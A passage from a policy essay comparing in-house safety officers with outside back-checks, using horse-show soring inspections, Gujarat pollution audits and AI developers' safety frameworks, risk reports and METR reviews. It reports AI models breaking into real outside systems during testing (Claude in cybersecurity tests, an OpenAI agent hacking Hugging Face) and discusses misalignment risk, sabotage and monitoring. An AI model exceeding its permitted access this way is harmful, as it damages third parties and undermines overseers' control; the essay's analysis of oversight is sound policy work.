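The officer should also have to commit to a finding before learning whether anyone will check it. At American horse shows, government vets have checked on the industry's own inspectors for decades, but the inspectors can see when a vet is there.

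### Horse shows with and without government vets

Some trainers injure a horse's front legs, for example with mustard oil or kerosene, because a horse in pain lifts its feet higher and may win prizes. This practice, called soring, is most common among Tennessee Walking Horses and related breeds. Congress banned sore horses from shows and sales in 1970. In 1976 it allowed show managers to appoint inspectors and encouraged this by limiting their liability. Managers can be liable for any sore horse that competes, but if they appoint an inspector, they are liable only for letting a horse compete after hearing that it is sore.

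Horse industry groups train and license these inspectors, and the groups or the show managers pay them. The inspectors work part-time and move between shows, so they are less tied to one employer than most in-house officers, but they still depend on the industry for their next job. The USDA Office of Inspector General's *Administration of the Horse Protection Program and the Slaughter Horse Transport Program* (2010) reports a further conflict of interest, which is that some inspectors also exhibited horses. An inspector who rejected an exhibitor's horse at one show might have their own horse inspected by that exhibitor at the next.

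One inspector told the auditors he gave exhibitors three warnings, which he called "freebies", before writing a ticket. He had written one ticket in the past year. Other inspectors made tickets out to stable hands or relatives so the trainer could avoid suspension.

The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), the USDA agency that enforces the ban, sends its own vets to some shows unannounced. The auditors had data on 1,607 shows between 2005 and 2008. APHIS attended 108 of them, or about 7 percent. The industry's inspectors issued 1,409 of their 3,029 violations at those 108 shows, which is about 13 per show, compared with about one per show when government vets were absent.

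Counting by show may exaggerate the difference, because APHIS may have gone to the bigger shows. APHIS's *Horse Protection* (2023) counts by horse instead. The table gives the share of inspections that found a violation among "performance" horses, which wear thick pads under their hooves and account for most soring. The bottom row combines all six years.

| Fiscal year | Industry inspectors, no government vets present | Industry inspectors, government vets present | Government vets |
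|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.5% | 4.0% | 12.5% |
| 2018 | 3.0% | 5.2% | 9.3% |
| 2019 | 4.3% | 10.0% | 25.9% |
| 2020 | 2.9% | 7.9% | 28.6% |
| 2021 | 1.9% | 7.1% | 39.7% |
| 2022 | 1.8% | 6.8% | 34.1% |
| All six years | 2.5% | 6.4% | 22.1% |

The last column probably overstates how many sore horses the industry's inspectors missed. Government vets chose most of their horses at random but some on suspicion, and APHIS's records don't separate the two.

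Comparing the industry's inspectors with and without government vets present avoids that problem. The difference could still be partly due to APHIS favouring shows where it expected trouble. But exhibitors may withdraw sore horses when they see government vets, which would make the difference look smaller than it is. One of the five shows the 2010 auditors attended shut down as soon as they arrived, before APHIS could inspect any horses.

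APHIS rejected inattention and poor training as explanations for the figures, largely because the inspectors were able to find sore horses when its vets were watching. It concluded that some inspectors were unwilling to examine horses properly. If so, much of the problem was deliberate leniency rather than unconscious bias. That is encouraging for back-checks, since an officer who knows about a violation can be deterred from hiding it. But being watched can also make an honest inspector look harder, so the figures can't fully separate the two.

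According to the Walking Horse Report, an industry group called SHOW complained that the auditors had attended only four shows and, as far as it knew, had interviewed none of the industry groups. APHIS says the auditors did interview officials from those groups. The small number of visits is a fair objection to the audit's finding that 3 of the 14 inspectors the auditors watched did not examine horses as the rules required, but it does not affect the comparison across 1,607 shows.

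The government's checks exposed the problem but did not fix it, and the gap was still there in 2022. One likely reason is that inspectors who did badly faced few consequences. Under the rules, an inspector who received two warning letters permanently lost their licence. APHIS had records of warning letters going back to 1979, but by 2010 nobody had lost a licence that way. At many shows, a government vet who found a sore horse could not write a ticket and had to persuade the industry's inspector to write it. In the reporting condition, a visit raised the chance of discovery (d), but the penalty (P) was close to zero.

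### The attempt to replace the industry's inspectors

The auditors recommended replacing the industry's inspectors with independent vets. They estimated the cost using one small show as an example, where the organiser had paid an inspector $175 to examine 158 horses. A vet might have charged $1,000, which would have added $5.22 per horse to entry fees of $30 to $60. APHIS agreed with the aim but proposed to license the inspectors itself instead of requiring vets.

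APHIS issued a similar rule in May 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Horse Protection Act* (2026), the agency would screen, train and authorise the new inspectors, but show managers would still appoint and pay them, so an inspector who rejected too many horses could still lose work.

In January 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down other parts of the rule, including its ban on certain pads, but upheld APHIS's power to replace the industry's inspectors. But APHIS has kept delaying the change. On November 23, 2026 it postponed what remained of the rule until December 31, 2027 (Mike-DefendAnimals, 2026, *USDA Delays Remaining Horse-Protection Reforms Until December 2027*).

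Ten days before the postponement, APHIS proposed to withdraw the 2024 rule and keep the industry's inspectors, who would face conflict-of-interest screening, competency tests run by experienced veterinarians, and closer monitoring. APHIS said that the 2024 rule could cost it up to $3.2 million more a year and that it had struggled to recruit inspectors, according to Crnkovic's *USDA moves to scrap controversial 2024 Horse Protection Act rules*. The public can comment on the proposal until December 14, 2026.

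Humane World for Animals' *USDA proposes sweeping rollback of protections against cruel practice of horse soring* (2026) calls the present arrangement a failed system of industry self-policing. The campaign group's criticism of the proposed training is reasonable, because APHIS itself decided in 2023 that poor training did not explain the missed violations. Closer monitoring is more promising, if inspectors who fail it lose their licences.

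The government's own checks now have less effect at the shows than they used to. During the 2026 season, APHIS has not told show managers or the industry's inspectors when its vets find a sore horse, and will not until exhibitors have a way to appeal. A horse that a government vet considers sore can therefore still compete if the industry's inspector passes it, though APHIS can later take action against the people responsible.

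### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best test of back-checks comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants choose and pay the outside auditors who measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial that changed this arrangement. The trial covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, which publishes evaluations of development programmes. New rules applied to 233 of the plants, and the other 240 stayed under the old ones.

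The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee, fixed in advance, from a central pool instead of from the plant.
- An independent technical agency back-checked a random sample of each auditor's readings. It measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
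- In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old rules, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. Auditors under the new rules reported more truthfully, and the share of plants they falsely passed as compliant fell sharply. This more accurate reporting led the plants to reduce their pollution.

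A regulator can also look for signs of false readings without visiting any plants, by checking whether an unusual number of a firm's results fall just inside a limit. Those results are good candidates to back-check first.

This is much stronger evidence than the horse-show figures. The researchers assigned plants to the new rules at random, so the two groups should have been similar at the start. The auditors also had to report a reading before they could know whether anyone would repeat it, whereas a horse-show inspector can be strict on the day the government vet comes and lenient the following week.

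But the trial tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much the back-checks contributed. Random assignment alone could have produced the same results. The bonus began only in the second year, so comparing the two years might give some indication of its effect, but other things could have changed between them.

The trial tested outside auditors, so its results apply to employees only by inference. A regulator can't assign a company's staff to it at random. It could pay them from a central pool, but that would nearly make them the regulator's own employees. Back-checks and accuracy bonuses are easier to apply to in-house officers, but these measures would probably have less effect alone, because the employer would still control the officers' salaries and promotions.

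### How many checks a regulator needs

Suppose a share p of an officer's approvals is wrong, and the regulator back-checks n of them at random. Each check has a probability of 1 - p of landing on a correct approval. The probability that all n checks do so is (1 - p)^n, so the probability of catching at least one wrong approval is

1 - (1 - p)^n

If 5 percent of approvals are wrong, checking 59 of them gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one error, but checking five gives about a 23 percent chance. The table shows how the numbers change with the error rate.

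| Share of approvals that are wrong | Chance of catching at least one with 5 checks | Chance with 59 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 45% | 299 |
| 5% | 23% | 95% | 59 |
| 10% | 41% | 99.8% | 29 |
| 20% | 67% | Over 99.9% | 14 |

For low error rates, the number of back-checks needed is roughly 3 divided by p. It hardly depends on how many approvals the officer makes, as long as there are many more approvals than back-checks. An officer who makes 10,000 approvals a year needs about as many back-checks as one who makes 1,000. Back-checking therefore suits sectors with many similar decisions, such as those on medicine batches, horses or the finished aircraft that Boeing and the FAA certified in alternate weeks.

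Finding out that an officer is unreliable takes far fewer checks than deterring a particular false approval. With 59 checks on 10,000 approvals, a regulator will probably detect a 5 percent error rate. But an officer considering passing one bad batch faces only a 0.6 percent chance that the regulator will check that batch. In the reporting condition, that chance is too small to matter unless the penalty is enormous. A regulator can improve the odds by checking riskier approvals more often, while keeping some checks random so that officers can't predict which approvals will go unchecked. It can also re-examine much more of an officer's past work after one bad result.

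The formula assumes that errors are spread independently across approvals. If an officer passes bad batches only on Fridays, when the warehouse is full, random checks will still find them at the expected rate, but a regulator that visits only on Tuesdays will find none.

### When there are few decisions

A frontier developer makes only a few major releases a year. Suppose it makes five, and its safety officer approves them all. The regulator could re-examine every one, which would avoid the risk of an unlucky sample, but it would learn very little about whether the officer is reliable. An officer who was wrong 45 percent of the time would still have about a 5 percent chance of getting all five right. At that rate of release, the regulator would need almost 12 years to collect 59 results, and by then the technology, and probably the officer, would have changed.

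The regulator would therefore have to judge each decision on its merits instead of relying on the officer's record. It would need to read the underlying evidence, repeat the most important tests and question the assumptions behind them, much as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did when it reviewed a risk report by the developer Anthropic in 2026. Each review takes far more work than re-examining a horse, though there are far fewer decisions to review.

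Sampling can still help with the smaller judgements that go into a release. Suppose a developer's staff have graded 2,000 of a model's answers as harmless or dangerous. A regulator could test with little work whether the staff grade too leniently by regrading 59 of those answers, chosen at random. If 5 percent of the grades were wrong, the regulator would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one mistake.

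Checking a sample of in-house findings would not show whether the staff had asked the model the right questions, just as sampling finished aircraft would not have exposed Boeing's assumption about how fast pilots react. The regulator has to look for such assumptions directly, and the staff who doubted them at the time are likely to be the most help in finding them.

### What the back-checker must know and see

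Back-checking also depends on the back-checker's ability to recognise errors. If a proportion p of approvals are wrong and the back-checker recognises a wrong one with probability q, the chance of catching at least one in n checks is 1 - (1 - pq)^n. With a 5 percent error rate, 59 checks give a 95 percent chance if the back-checker recognises every error, but only 78 percent if they miss half. The regulator would then need 119 checks to reach 95 percent. When there are only a few decisions to check, the regulator can't make up for a weak back-checker by doing more checks. This is a serious problem for AI regulation because the US government is short of technical expertise.

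Government inspectors who check in-house findings need supervision too. The USDA Office of Inspector General (2025) found that APHIS had no formal conflict-of-interest policy for the vets who inspect at horse shows. APHIS also could not confirm that all the vets who inspected in 2024 had completed their ethics training. In a limited review, the auditors found that vets had not followed some standard procedures. APHIS accepted the findings and has since introduced standards of conduct.

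When two inspectors disagree, the second may be wrong. APHIS's 2026 proposal would require two of its vets to examine a horse independently and agree on a violation before notifying the person responsible for the horse. Suppose each vet recognises 80 percent of sore horses and wrongly condemns 5 percent of sound ones, and their errors are independent. If both must agree, they would wrongly condemn 0.25 percent of sound horses but catch only 64 percent of sore ones. That may be a sensible way to decide whether to disqualify a horse, but a regulator that only wants to measure an inspector's performance would lose useful information if it ignored every case in which its vets disagreed.

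The back-checker must also see what the in-house officer saw. This is difficult with horses because their condition can change within hours. A trainer can numb a leg before one inspection and not before the next. APHIS has resisted longer gaps between inspection and competition partly because a trainer could use the time to injure a horse that had already passed. Two inspections may therefore differ because the horse changed, not because the first inspector was wrong.

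With complex technology, the greater danger is that the back-checker sees only the evidence the firm selected. An FAA engineer who had repeated Boeing's safety analysis without knowing about the ten-second simulator test could have reached the same mistaken conclusion as the company. A regulator back-checking an AI release would need the model version that the developer's staff tested, all test results, including those from failed and abandoned tests, and any written objections from staff. The regulator should also be able to interview those staff without their managers present, since they may know things that aren't in the records.

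## What AI developers' internal safety staff do now

Frontier developers employ people who judge whether a new model is safe enough to use or release. These staff follow a safety framework, a document in which the developer explains how it assesses and limits severe risks. The developer writes the framework, chooses who applies it and can change it.

### Who makes the judgement

Anthropic has published a good deal about its process. Safety staff test a model and write a report on its risks, and other employees review the report. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), an early example, had four authors and two internal reviewers. Anthropic published the internal review alongside an outside one by METR. Reviewers who know the public will read their criticism have more reason to be careful, but the two internal reviewers still worked for the company whose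 models they were judging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also has a section in which Claude, the company's own model, reviews part of the assessment.

A senior officer oversees these teams. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer approved training and release decisions with the chief executive, interpreted the policy, and received staff reports of possible violations. Anthropic filled the post itself. The first two officers were co-founders: Sam McCandlish, until October 2024, and then Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer.

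Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the new version as giving the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust a veto over big advances in capabilities. Anthropic set up the trust, a group of outsiders who own no shares in the company, to choose a majority of its directors. Mowshowitz also notes that the company can change the policy at any time. The vetoes are therefore much weaker than a Qualified Person's legal power to withhold a signature.

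The trust gained further powers in April 2026. According to Anthropic (2026), it can ask for an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers Anthropic selects. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not asked for a review of the August report when it appeared.

OpenAI gives its chief executive more say in the decision. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews test results and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership decides whether to follow the advice, and the board can reverse that decision. At Google DeepMind, internal councils approve plans for dealing with a dangerous capability.

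| Who judges | Who appoints them | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams and internal reviewers | Company managers | Senior officers and the chief executive |
| Anthropic's chief science officer | The company | Nobody on a veto, but the company can change the policy |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership | Chief executive and board |
| OpenAI's board safety committee | The board | The full board |
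| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Existing trustees | Nobody on a veto, but the company can change the policy |

Everyone in the first three rows of the table depends on the company's executives or board for pay and promotion. The trust and the board committee are more independent, but they work part-time and get most of their information from the staff listed above them. Equitable Life's directors relied on their actuary for information in much the same way.

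### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which must describe, among other things, the internal governance that ensures staff carry it out. Developers must also publish a risk summary for each new model and, normally every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from using models internally. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling, Murray and colleagues think it is unclear what would count as breaking a framework (*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025).

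SB 53 lets the company decide who does this work, what authority they have, and which of its promises become enforceable. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces an exchange in which the safety advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic for writing a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use of its models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Under this arrangement, an in-house officer who finds that the company has broken its stronger, voluntary policy may have no violation of SB 53 to report.

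New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have required each developer to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Later amendments brought the Act close to California's law and replaced this requirement with a general duty to describe internal governance. New York allows developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee them. The department has long vetted the people who run banks and insurers, but the Act does not give it the same role at AI companies.

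The EU goes furthest. Developers can show that they comply with its AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, and Commitment 8 of the Code concerns who inside the company is responsible for severe risks. It divides the job into four parts:

- oversight, by a committee of the board or another suitable independent body
- ownership, by the executives whose work creates the risk, such as the head of research
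- support and monitoring, by an executive such as a chief risk officer
- assurance, by someone such as a head of internal audit.

Under the Code, the executive in charge of monitoring must not also run research or product development. This is hard to reconcile with making a chief science officer responsible for compliance, although a company could give the monitoring role to somebody else. Signatories must also give the people in these roles enough staff, money, computing power and access to information, which the Kent mortuary's designated individuals lacked.

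None of the three lets a regulator reject a candidate for these posts, block a dismissal or require the developer to explain why someone left, though a regulator can penalise a developer that breaks the rules. Britain's FCA, by contrast, can reject a bank's candidate for head of compliance.

### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed a one-page accord at the White House on September 29, 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an external auditor, and an independent board committee to receive reports from the team and the auditor.

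The accord is voluntary. President Trump called it "morally binding", but the administration announced no way to enforce it, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the government's AI task force, took a tougher line in an October interview. He said the government would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done the work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

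In early December, the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines, which Stan (2026) sets out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, 2026, each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance.

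A company probably cannot recruit an independent safety team in four weeks, though it can rename an existing one. The accord also requires the team both to check that the controls work and to fix any that do not, so at its next check it will be judging its own repairs. GE Aviation's engineer had the same conflict with his engine tests. A company could avoid this by having the people who build the controls repair them, so that the team only does the checking.

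The board committee could be the most useful part if its members are independent and the team can meet them without executives present, as compliance chiefs at American funds do with their independent directors. The published commitments do not include such a meeting, and they leave the company to appoint, pay and dismiss the team.

### Twelve frameworks, scored

Some of this would be new to most of the industry, at least judging by developers' written frameworks. In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, published scores for the frameworks of twelve developers. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each of the 780 scores came with supporting quotations, reasons and suggestions for improvement.

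Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. The median score was 0 percent on whether the framework provided for a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75 percent because it described a similar post in detail. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25 percent for mentioning a related role, and the other eight companies scored 0 percent. Seven of the twelve scored 0 percent on internal audit.

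These scores measure what companies promised in writing, so they can understate actual oversight. OpenAI, for example, had a safety advisory group whether or not its framework earned points for an executive risk officer. The scores can also overstate oversight, because the study assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Anthropic's 75 percent presumably rewarded the Responsible Scaling Officer, a post then held by a co-founder who was also in charge of the company's science. A British regulator would have questioned one person holding both roles. The benchmark came from an earlier paper by SaferAI researchers and others, who think AI developers should manage risk much as older industries do.

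The results still help show which improvements are within reach. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75 percent on governance, compared with a median of 20 percent, the largest gap among the study's four areas. Developers can appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor without a scientific breakthrough, but they may need one to measure the risk from a new model.

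Some of the scores are already out of date. Anthropic's score applied to a policy that the company replaced two months later, and the new teams under the accord will come after all of the scores.

### METR's reviews as a test of in-house judgement

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, so readers can compare the conclusions of the company's staff with an outside assessment of the same case. The 186-page August report covers February to July 2026. In it, Anthropic's staff rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, as "low". They had rated it "very low" in the previous report, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The increase suggests that the staff were not only trying to please their employer.

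They argued mainly that the models were unlikely to be able to cause serious harm unnoticed, that the models were unlikely to be severely misaligned, and that safeguards would probably catch some of what went wrong. For the worst case, severe and undetected misalignment that shows up everywhere, the report claimed only that safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

In October, METR gave its view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It put much less trust in the safeguards and in Anthropic's training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the report's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

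The difference in reasons matters because models keep getting more capable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe requires three things: a capable model, a misaligned one and a failure of the safeguards. The company's staff put the chance of each at 10 percent, for a total risk of 0.1 percent. Outsiders put the chance that the model is capable enough at 1 percent, that it is misaligned at 50 percent and that the safeguards fail at 20 percent, which also comes to 0.1 percent. If the next model is much stronger and both groups put the chance that it is capable enough at 50 percent, the staff's estimate rises to 0.5 percent and the outsiders' to 5 percent. A regulator that had recorded only the matching totals would not have known to expect this gap.

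Jurkovic and colleagues could not settle which side was right. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight, so they mostly saw evidence the company had selected. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut the review, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Examples that appeared only in the internal version made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator that relied on the published report would therefore have been too confident in that monitoring.

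METR's other reviews follow a similar pattern. In a March 2026 review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but thought several steps in the argument were weak. Anthropic's February report also concluded that the risk from models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, because it relied mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Employees who build and use a model know it well, but are also the people most likely to share the company's view of it.

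The reviewers had much better access for the August report's section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk was low. Anthropic's staff had not concluded that its models had crossed the company's early warning threshold by July, but METR thought it plausible that they had.

In each of these reviews METR was less convinced than Anthropic's staff. This suggests that the staff lean towards reassurance, because if their mistakes were only random, outsiders should sometimes have found them too cautious. But four reviews by one organisation are a small sample, and METR may attract people who worry more about AI. None of the reviews showed that Anthropic's staff had hidden anything from their readers or stated a conclusion they did not believe.

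Two episodes from the summer bear on whether in-house staff notice problems at all. The August report disclosed that one of the company's classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff gathering material for METR in August came across a set of transcripts they had overlooked, which contained a fourth break-in. They then searched some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

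Anthropic disclosed both problems itself, which is good evidence of candour. Its staff, like the mortuary's designated individuals, had trouble noticing the problems among so much material. In the second case, preparing for an outside check was enough to reveal the problem.

### Shares and careers

Most people at frontier developers own shares or expect to receive them. In the reporting condition, shares add a cost that does not depend on retaliation. Let V be the value of an officer's holding and f the fraction by which her report would reduce it. She now reports if

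r × L + f × V < d × P + C

If dismissal protection cuts the hypothetical engineer's chance of retaliation to 20 percent, reporting costs her $80,000 and silence costs her $85,000, so she reports. If she also owns $1 million in shares and expects her report to lower their price by only 1 percent, reporting costs her $90,000 and she stays silent. Laws against retaliation can't prevent the extra $10,000 loss, because it comes from the fall in share price.

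Shares can also encourage honesty. Suppose the price would fall by 20 percent if the problem came out later. A 5 percent chance of discovery then adds $10,000 to the cost of silence, bringing it to $95,000, so she reports after all. But this works only if she expects to still own the shares when the problem comes out. Anthropic's public listing in November 2026 weakens the effect by making it easier for staff to sell. Former employees can also now sell without the company's help, which should make them freer to speak than Daniel Kokotajlo was when he left OpenAI. A developer could keep the good effect by paying its safety officers partly in shares they can't sell for, say, five years, or remove both effects by paying them entirely in cash.

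McCandlish, a founder of Anthropic and its first Responsible Scaling Officer, still leads much of its safety work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. McCandlish defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risk.

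The safety and commercial reasons for removing the evidence may well both be sound, but because they supported the same decision, an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed. The decision would be more persuasive if it came from someone without a founder's stake. A regulator with the right to see the removed evidence could also judge the reasons without revealing anything to competitors.

These staff have few other frontier developers to join. A safety researcher with a reputation for blocking releases may quickly run out of potential employers, whereas a bank's compliance head can apply to hundreds of firms. But AI researchers are in great demand, and safety specialists can also work for evaluators, universities or governments, usually for less money. Someone who has already made a fortune from shares can afford to lose the job.

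Many safety staff have left. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw its safety reports on 12 launches, resigned in 2026 and published an essay explaining why. He wrote that the AI companies were not being nearly careful enough, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. He also could not recall a colleague at OpenAI with experience making aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI replied that the core of this criticism was correct, and that practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer enough to prevent serious incidents.

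Robinson's second complaint is directly relevant to the case for relying on in-house staff. A team can understand the models very well and still know very little about how complicated organisations fail. Hiring a few people from aviation or nuclear safety would be a cheap way to start adding that knowledge.

Not every departure is evidence of pressure over findings. Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic's head of safeguards research, resigned in February 2026, days after the company released Claude Opus 4.6. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Drops Claude Risk Report Days After Its AI Safety Chief Resigns* reports that his public letter was about global crises and how hard it is to let values guide decisions under pressure. Anthropic has not linked his departure to its report on the model's risks.

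If the safety staff most worried about a company's direction resign, those who write its next risk report will on average be more comfortable with that direction, even if no manager chose them for that reason. Regulators would learn something by interviewing departing safety staff, but developers do not currently have to tell regulators when someone leaves.

### Races to release

A developer can lose its lead through a delay of a few weeks, so safety staff often have to finish testing by a date someone else has set. The clearest reported case is at OpenAI, whose agent hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing in July 2026. A *New York Times* investigation based on company emails, summarised by Duball, reported that the company had ignored security concerns staff raised months earlier. Executives had also pressed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security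 checks. Boeing representatives similarly raised doubts about MCAS with colleagues, to no effect.

Developers do sometimes slow down. OpenAI announced that August that it would develop models more slowly while it overhauled its research and training systems, and it delayed a release because of a safety review, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). But it did so after the hack had damaged its reputation and given it more reason to be careful. Anthropic is a stronger example. Amodei says the company had its powerful Mythos models in February 2026 but held them back from general release until June, when it had better safeguards against misuse for hacking. He thinks Anthropic probably lost a good part of a lead of several months as a result. He also points to filters on biology questions so strict that competitors use them as a selling point against Anthropic. This is his own account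 of his company's conduct, though customers could see both the delay and the filters.

Racing also affects judgement in a way that has little to do with money. Amodei argues that a developer can raise standards across the industry far more effectively if it is at the frontier. After Calvin criticised an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place", Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better but stood by the broader strategy.

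The strategy may be right, but an in-house officer who believes in it has a moral reason to approve a doubtful release, because falling behind would also count as a loss for safety. In the reporting condition, conscience is normally a reason to speak up, but for this officer it is also partly a reason to stay silent. A drug company's quality controller seldom believes that the world will be safer if her firm outsells its rivals. Most of the usual safeguards depend on the officer's principles being different from the employer's interest, so they would do little when an officer sincerely thinks the two coincide.

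### Standards that the employer can change

An AI developer's staff compare a model with thresholds that their own company wrote, often using tests that colleagues designed, whereas a Qualified Person compares a batch with specifications that the regulator has approved. Bias towards an employer tends to be stronger when a question leaves more room for judgement, and these thresholds leave a lot of room. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve developers scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition.

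The tests are also unreliable. Anthropic has warned that results can change with small design choices, such as whether a question is multiple-choice (Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). By February 2026 the company was finding it hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating research, and said that ruling this out required more subjective assessments than it would like. In the August report, its best tests of this ability had become too easy to show differences between models.

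That threshold shows how much room there can be for judgement. Anthropic had defined it as AI doubling the rate of progress, and in April 2026 it clarified that this meant progress in what models can do, not in researchers' productivity. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as before October 2025, but considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. With a range that wide, honest staff could have argued in August either that the threshold had been met or that it hadn't. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it had already been crossed. On November 10, five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

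Anthropic has also changed its rules after finding that it had not kept them. In October 2024 it reported several lapses from the first year of its policy, including a round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline. It judged that the lapses posed minimal risk and extended the interval between tests to six months to avoid rushing them. In May 2025 it narrowed the range of insiders its stricter security standard had to protect against. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it deployed under that standard.

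An in-house officer cannot hold a company to a rule that the company can rewrite while she is applying it, even if each change is reasonable, as these may have been. The three-day delay in testing probably harmed nobody, and Anthropic published both the lapses and the changes. Amodei's argument for flexibility also has merit, because a threshold written in 2023 may make little sense for a model built in 2026.

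Developers could protect the officer and keep most of the flexibility by setting the thresholds and tests for each model before its results come in, and applying any later change only to the next model. If a company needed an exception, the officer could record how the model would have done under the old rule and why the standard was changed, so that the regulator would see both.

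## Proposals for internal safety officers and their rivals

A developer's safety officer currently holds a post created by the company and applies the company's own rules. Some proposals would change the officer's position by law, while others would have outsiders check compliance instead.

### A named executive

The lightest proposal comes from a developer, Anthropic. Its 2025 *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* would require large developers to write a safety framework and name a "primarily responsible corporate officer" for implementing and complying with it. A company would have to certify its compliance publicly and, before releasing a model, confirm that it had implemented the framework. An attorney general could seek civil penalties for material violations, but the company would have 30 days to correct them.

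The proposal gives the regulator none of the seven means of making the officer independent. The company would choose the officer, set their pay and decide whether to dismiss them. The officer would be judging their own work and would have no power to stop a release. They also could not withhold a signature, because the certificate would come from the company.

Naming a responsible person is still of some use. After an accident, investigators would know whom to question first, and executives could not all claim that the framework was somebody else's job. But the Kent hospitals had a named person for their mortuary during most of the years of abuse, and this did little good. The 30 days allowed for correcting a violation also work better for a late document than for a premature release. A company could correct its violation by running a required test a month after releasing a model, but the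 public would already have had the model during that time.

### An audit team that reports to the board

Schuett wants developers to set up internal audit teams as part of a division of labour common in banking. Research and product teams manage the risks they create, and safety and compliance staff help and challenge them. Internal auditors test whether this arrangement works and report to the board. If the safety team reported that a filter blocked 99 percent of dangerous requests, the auditors would ask who chose the requests and whether anyone still checked the filter after release. By asking such questions, auditors might have found the gap in Anthropic's classifier in less than eleven months.

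The practical choices are the subject of a paper by Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. They divide the possible work into three levels:

| What the auditors examine | Example | How fast findings go out of date | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what it can really do | Fast | High |
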